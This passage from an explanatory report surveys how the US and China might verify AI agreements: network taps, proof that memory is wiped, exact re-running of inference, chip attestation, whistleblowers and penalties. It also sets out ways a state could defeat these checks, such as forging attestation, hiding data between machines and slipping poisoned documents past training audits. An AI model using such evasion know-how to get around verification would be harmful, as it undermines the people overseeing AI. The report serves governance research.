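| Removing hidden messages from traffic | A network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed | Shown in the laboratory |
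| Running requests again exactly | Tests on several Nvidia chips | Shown in the laboratory |
| Wiping memory | Tests on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server | Shown in the laboratory |
| Sealed room with rival computers | Warhead systems for much simpler tasks | Designed only |
| Low-cost protection against radio and power-line leaks | Specialised products made mostly by hand | Designed only |

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building several of the parts. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it describes a pilot that will combine network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot will use a statistical comparison that tolerates small differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and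 publishes its results, including failures.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their estimate does not cover the guards, the sealed room or installation in a large data centre.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a connection that carries 400 gigabits per second. An ordinary 32-core server could hash packets of 1,500 bytes or more as fast as they arrived, but it could not keep up with the smallest packets, which can arrive at up to 595 million per second. A specialised network card reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Putting a server on every connection would also take up a lot of space, so Amodo plans to try a smaller device whose circuits it can configure for the task.

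The two fastest functions in these tests, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. In Cankaya's design, B would need the key to check the tap's output, but neither function is meant to resist forgery by someone who knows the key, so B might be able to construct an innocent record with the same hash as a forbidden one. Public hash functions such as BLAKE3 avoid this problem, but in Amodo's tests BLAKE3 kept up only with the largest packets, of 9,000 bytes. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that configurable chips can calculate SHA-3, another public hash function, fast enough, but knows of no commercial product that does this.

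### Proving that memory is empty

A memory wipe would remove any model or training record that B had hidden on its servers. Amodo uses a method called proof of secure erasure so that A doesn't have to trust B to delete everything. B fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that A supplies, and A then asks for the numbers at random locations. If B returns them quickly enough, it must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else.

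The numbers depend on one another, so that B cannot throw one away and quickly calculate it again. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, B has one millisecond to answer. At the speed Amodo measured for the server's main processor, the number of hashes that B could calculate in that time is:

40.9 million per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900

Amodo arranged the numbers so that recovering a missing one takes at least 65,536 hashes. A processor more than 1.6 times as fast could defeat this setting. To prevent this, A could require more hashes or allow less time. Amodo thinks a millisecond is already more than a data-centre network needs.

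Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, along with an attached disk. It then measured the method's speed on an H200 server. It estimates from these results that wiping the working memory of a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. This figure replaces an earlier estimate that left out part of the security requirement.

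Disks are much slower, and wiping a tray with 15 terabytes of disk space could take more than 24 hours. If A required a weekly wipe, B would lose about 14 per cent of its computing time, compared with 0.4 per cent if the servers had no disks. Amodo is considering whether data centres could keep the disks elsewhere. All the connected machines also have to be full at the same moment, or B could move hidden data from one to another.

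The wipe would leave some memory untouched because the machine still needs some basic software, but Amodo expects this to be less than a gigabyte. The 200-gigabyte model would not fit in that space, but a small program could.

### Whether exact repetition would burden every workload

One reader objected in the comments that requiring exact repetition would slow down all of B's work, legitimate or not. Every piece of software would have to give the same result each time, and a single update could break this. Some of the software also belongs to companies that do not let outsiders change it. B would then have a strong reason to move its important work to data centres outside the agreement.

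In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya replied that inference is usually repeatable already. Cankaya ran unmodified software on several types of Nvidia chip, and repeated runs gave identical results when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size normally changes while a model is in use, and B can record it as a single number at each step. Only one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave results that varied between runs, because of how the software handled its compressed weights.

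The checker does not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. In one test with a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program is slow, but Cankaya's figures suggest that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time.

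Exact results also reveal some kinds of cheating. If B secretly adds a request to a batch, the chips may round their calculations differently, which changes the results for the declared requests. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the software processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's, gives the same results at any batch size, so an agreement might have to require software whose results vary with batch size.

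The critic accepted the reply for inference but not for training, where Cankaya has not tested the method. Gensyn's exactly repeatable training run was about five times slower than normal, but it was designed to give identical results on very different machines. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports little loss of speed from software that gives repeatable results on its own system. It is not yet clear how much the requirement would burden other developers.

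The same critic also raised the problem of false alarms. If A checked 3,000 requests a day and one in a thousand honest requests looked suspicious, A would have to investigate about three cases a day in that data centre alone. A might begin to dismiss these cases, and B could then hide real violations among them. Cankaya recognises the danger and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but the draft does not set out a procedure.

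### Data centres that nobody declares

Another reader pointed out that the design would not stop B from breaking the rules in a secret data centre. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of the proposal because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

MIRI's own proposal for a treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on tracking AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. If the two governments knew how many chips the factories had made, they could look for any missing from the declared data centres. But chips already in circulation may be impossible to trace, and the H20 dispute suggests China would object to a tracking system controlled by an American company.

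The IAEA has a comparable procedure for nuclear material, in which each facility lists everything it holds and inspectors check the list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers the equivalent for AI hardware sound in principle but rates its current feasibility as low. It would need an international body with the power to demand the lists, and none exists. Krawec rates a public database of news reports, shipping records and company announcements as much more feasible, since researchers could build it without any government's permission. It might help find a hidden data centre but could not show that there were none.

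### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but on a much smaller scale than Cankaya's design would require. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had repeatedly tried to reopen the subject.

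After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Each government decides what to report through an incident channel, so the channel does not require either side to inspect the other's computers.

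On 24 November Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how the two countries might go further. They divide the possible methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Cankaya's design draws on all three, since it needs inspectors, could use zero-knowledge proofs and depends on equipment inside the data centre. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They present none of the methods as ready for an agreement, and call for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

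The two governments would also need organisations to carry out the checks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It expects the talks to produce, over at least one to two years, a flexible set of arrangements, such as technical exchanges between experts under political supervision, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

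## Which mechanisms are mature and what each leaves to trust

How far a mechanism can be trusted depends on who controls the building, so the table gives each one two grades. The "friendly host" grade covers ordinary commercial use and use between allies. The "hostile state" grade is the furthest stage anyone has reached against a determined government.

| Mechanism | Claim supported | Friendly host | Hostile state | Largest demonstration | Cost | Root of trust | Main weakness |
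|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | Behaviour | Deployed | Deployed | CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM models | Testers' time and chips | The testers and their questions | Can miss a backdoor |
| Signed hashes | Identity | Deployed for software, newer for models | Same | Files of any size | Very low | The developer's key and the log | Do not show what the file contains or what is running |
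| Weight fingerprints | History (ancestry only) | Laboratory | Laboratory | 210 pairs of models | Access to both sets of weights | The statistical method | A skilled thief might disguise a model |
| Nvidia attestation | Custody, identity | Deployed | Designed only | Commercial servers with eight GPUs | Up to 7.5% of output with adapted software, 13–39% with standard software | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | Cheap equipment can forge the processor's report |
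| Response-time location check | Custody (location only) | Deployed | Designed only | More than 100,000 GPUs | $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | The chip's key and the landmark servers | Accurate to about 32 km at best |
| Enclave evaluation | Behaviour | Piloted | Designed only | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 minutes for five questions in 2024 | The chipmakers and the enclave's host | Has handled only fixed questions |
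| Proof-of-Learning and exact repetition | History | Laboratory | Laboratory with public data, otherwise designed only | 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times the training time for exact repetition | The verifier's own computers | Samples miss small changes, and forgeries can pass approximate checks |
| Kaizen's proof of training | History | Laboratory | Laboratory | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per training step | Mathematics and the checking software | Far too slow for leading models |
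| FlashProve's proof of answers | Identity | Laboratory | Laboratory | 400.7 billion parameters | 70–95 times the computation | Mathematics and the checking software | Covers a slightly different version of the model |
| Cankaya's data-centre monitoring | Custody, identity | Designed only | Designed only | Separate parts only | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Optical parts that both sides can inspect | Cannot find undeclared data centres |

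The grades for attestation, location checks and enclave evaluation fall the most when the host is hostile, because B's own hardware supplies the evidence. Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs keep the same grade because the verifier can check them on its own computers.

Even a deployed technology may not be available where a state needs it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attestation of a model's answers as "near-term" because cloud companies already sell enclaves but have not built them into the services people use to access AI. For example, Google rents out confidential virtual machines but does not offer this protection to users of its Gemini interface.

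By the same standard, the nationality rule of June 2026 was not mature either, since Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it.

### How the main surveys judge readiness

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. It also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to cover. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, the Initiative expects only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

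The initiative thinks states can already verify transfers of AI resources, including shared models, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. It expects the same condition to apply after the five years, and its rating for this group of agreements stays the same. Better tools would help only a little, because the main risk is what the recipient does after the transfer.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would not have to depend on any one of them. They assume a government is determined to hide its violations, but they consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That limit suits the search for a secret training run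 better than the protection of a shared model, since the 200-gigabyte model in the running example fits on a single B300. They expect states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat, but also that leaders strongly want the agreement to work. They judge that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. For example, if chips cannot securely report their own location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 restatement of their work, says such inspections could begin almost immediately.

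The surveys disagree most about the enclaves in today's chips. The Oxford Martin initiative thinks a rapid rollout is possible because some leading chips already have them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips are secure enough, and calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The TEE.fail attack on processor enclaves supports their doubts. But the Oxford Martin proposal includes continuous hardware monitoring, so an attacker would have to attach a device without the inspectors noticing.

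They also differ on separate monitoring devices. The initiative thinks states might design, build and install these in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough network taps would require companies to redesign the hardware around the chips, and that precise checks might need a device for every chip. Part of the difference comes from how much traffic the devices would have to cover, since a tap on a data centre's outside connections is much easier to install than taps on every link between chips.

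Newer assessments support the case for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and considers physical inspection the only verification method deployable now. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. New chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Governments could require such features more easily while advanced chipmaking is concentrated, but the paper estimates that this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036. These are one author's judgements, and one of them relies on the outdated claim that Nvidia's enclaves cannot span several GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of checking chip exports and rate only on-site inspection as both established and highly effective.

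### The running example between two friendly states

Suppose A and B are allies, and B wants to host A's 100-billion-parameter model in a commercial data centre. They could do most of this with existing products:

1. Officials exchange public keys in person. A's developer signs the 200-gigabyte file and records its hash in a public log.
2. B's AI institute tests the model in an enclave, which signs a certificate containing the scores and the same hash.
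3. A's key server releases the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. The approved software on those machines checks the hash again before it runs the model.
4. Landmark servers in B time the chips' replies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up an anomaly with a video inspection or a visit.
5. A's developer signs a declaration of how it trained the model.

The hash connects the first three steps, which together show that the file A approved is the one B's institute tested and the one now answering requests.

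If B compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests using ordinary hash checks for every step that gives the same result each time, which can include compression. A could compress its own copy with the same program and compare hashes. Most developers' training runs are not exactly repeatable, so B has to take the declaration in step 5 largely on trust. An ally may accept this if courts in both states would hold the developer responsible for a false declaration.

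Some of these checks can fail together. Someone who extracted the attestation key from a server's processor could use it to obtain the weights in step 3. If B's institute had tested the model on the same server, they could also forge the certificate in step 2. The location check, which uses the GPU's key, would not detect this because the server would not have moved. The signature from step 1 would still be valid, but it would only confirm that the stolen weights were authentic.

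A simple calculation shows how much a shared root of trust matters. Suppose each of three checks has a 20 per cent chance of missing a theft. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the thief has broken a root of trust on which all three depend, so that none of them works. The chance of missing the theft becomes:

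0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 10.7 per cent

Adding more checks with the same root cannot bring this below 10 per cent. A second set of three checks with a different root would reduce it to about 1.1 per cent (10.7 per cent of 10.7 per cent).

For this reason, the Oxford Martin initiative proposes running two systems in parallel, one based on enclaves and the other on network monitoring. But both rely on inspectors to examine the hardware. Both would also analyse their evidence in the same neutral data centre, so anyone who secretly controlled it could defeat both systems.

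### The running example between two rivals

If A and B are rivals, A cannot rely on a key inside a chip that B controls. The two states could instead put the servers in a building that both guard, with taps on every cable leaving it. They would exchange signing keys in person, as the allies do, but accept a file only if it appeared in logs run by both states.

To confirm which model was running, computers from A, B and a third country would recompute a random sample of its answers. Xia and colleagues note that repeating a calculation with several providers requires only one of them to be honest. B's testers could bring their questions to the same building and run them with code both sides had approved.

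Training history would remain the weakest part. B could repeat some segments of the training run inside the building, but would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

A might also want to stop B from using the servers to train another model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Answering questions sends little data between groups, whereas groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full update at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of ten megabits per second, sending it would take:

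1.6 trillion bits / 10 million bits per second ≈ 44 hours

The same connection could carry more than a million characters of text every second. The limit has to be this strict because some training methods exchange updates only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that INTELLECT-1's computers exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. A one-gigabit connection could send the 200 gigabytes in 27 minutes, so it would not prevent such training. Even the stricter limit would let each group of 128 chips train a smaller model by itself.

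Nobody has built this combination. The guards and cameras could be ready long before the rival computers in their sealed room, which exist only as a design.

A joint building also provides no information about computers elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. It concludes that as violations require less computing power, monitoring declared sites remains workable but finding hidden ones does not. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. It has matched only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

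Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The eight B300 GPUs in a server together use about nine kilowatts, less than a thousandth of that, and any one of them could run a stolen copy of A's model.

### What people still have to do

Inspectors have to check that the machines in the agreed building are real and haven't been tampered with, and that the people they meet are who they claim to be. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm while inspectors examined the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the names and credentials of company representatives before a visit, and testing that equipment works instead of only reading its labels.

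Whistleblowers can report violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly meet the verifier in person. Every meeting would be the same length, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The verifier could reward whistleblowers, but only after independently confirming their reports. The two states would agree in advance on what employees may disclose.

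This works best against violations that involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 per cent

For a theft that involved ten people, it would be only about 10 per cent. A government could also reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening them. As AI takes over more engineering work, secret projects will need fewer people.

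Interviews can expose a violation when employees' accounts conflict, even if nobody intends to reveal it. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

The surveys differ on how far states can rely on these methods. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. The Oxford Martin initiative considers them too unreliable to be the only basis for an agreement, but values how quickly states could set them up. For a shared model, the initiative's caution seems right, because copying a file takes far fewer people than training a model, so fewer people could report it.

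### After a failed check

A failed check often doesn't prove cheating. A machine may fail attestation because its firmware is out of date, and a congested network can make a chip seem far away. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that if someone repeats an ordinary training run and gets a different hash, the mismatch "proves nothing". Gensyn's exactly repeatable run is an exception, since a mismatch there would mean that someone had made an error or given a false account.

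Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. A would first ask B for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. If that did not settle the matter, A could examine the suspicious site more closely, with larger samples or more interviews. B might then allow the checks to reveal more than a pass or fail, or let people both states accept read its records. In an emergency, A could demand that B switch off the servers during the investigation. A could also impose part of a penalty while the evidence remained uncertain, so that B could not benefit from repeated small violations that were each hard to prove.

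Switching off the power works only on machines both sides know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a reliable last resort for monitored sites. But if B has already copied the decrypted weights, it can run the copy elsewhere. A cannot recall the copy, repair its faults or restore safeguards that B has removed.

A can still stop supplying new versions, restrict B's access to chips or other models, and demand compensation. The threat of losing future versions may deter B, since a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. That threat would matter less to a government that needed the model for a single cyberattack or could use the copy to develop its own models.

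Penalties also depend on relations between the governments. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the United States can fine a foreign company for breaking its export rules, but criminal cases against people abroad involve extradition, and tracing chips may require access to foreign companies' records. An ally might help with both, but B's government would have no reason to if it had ordered the theft. The IAEA leaves enforcement to states and reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto sanctions.

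An off switch in B's chips would let A act without waiting for a court or the Security Council. It could stop a stolen model from running on those chips, but not on others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to reject a switch controlled by one government, and finds that nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share control.
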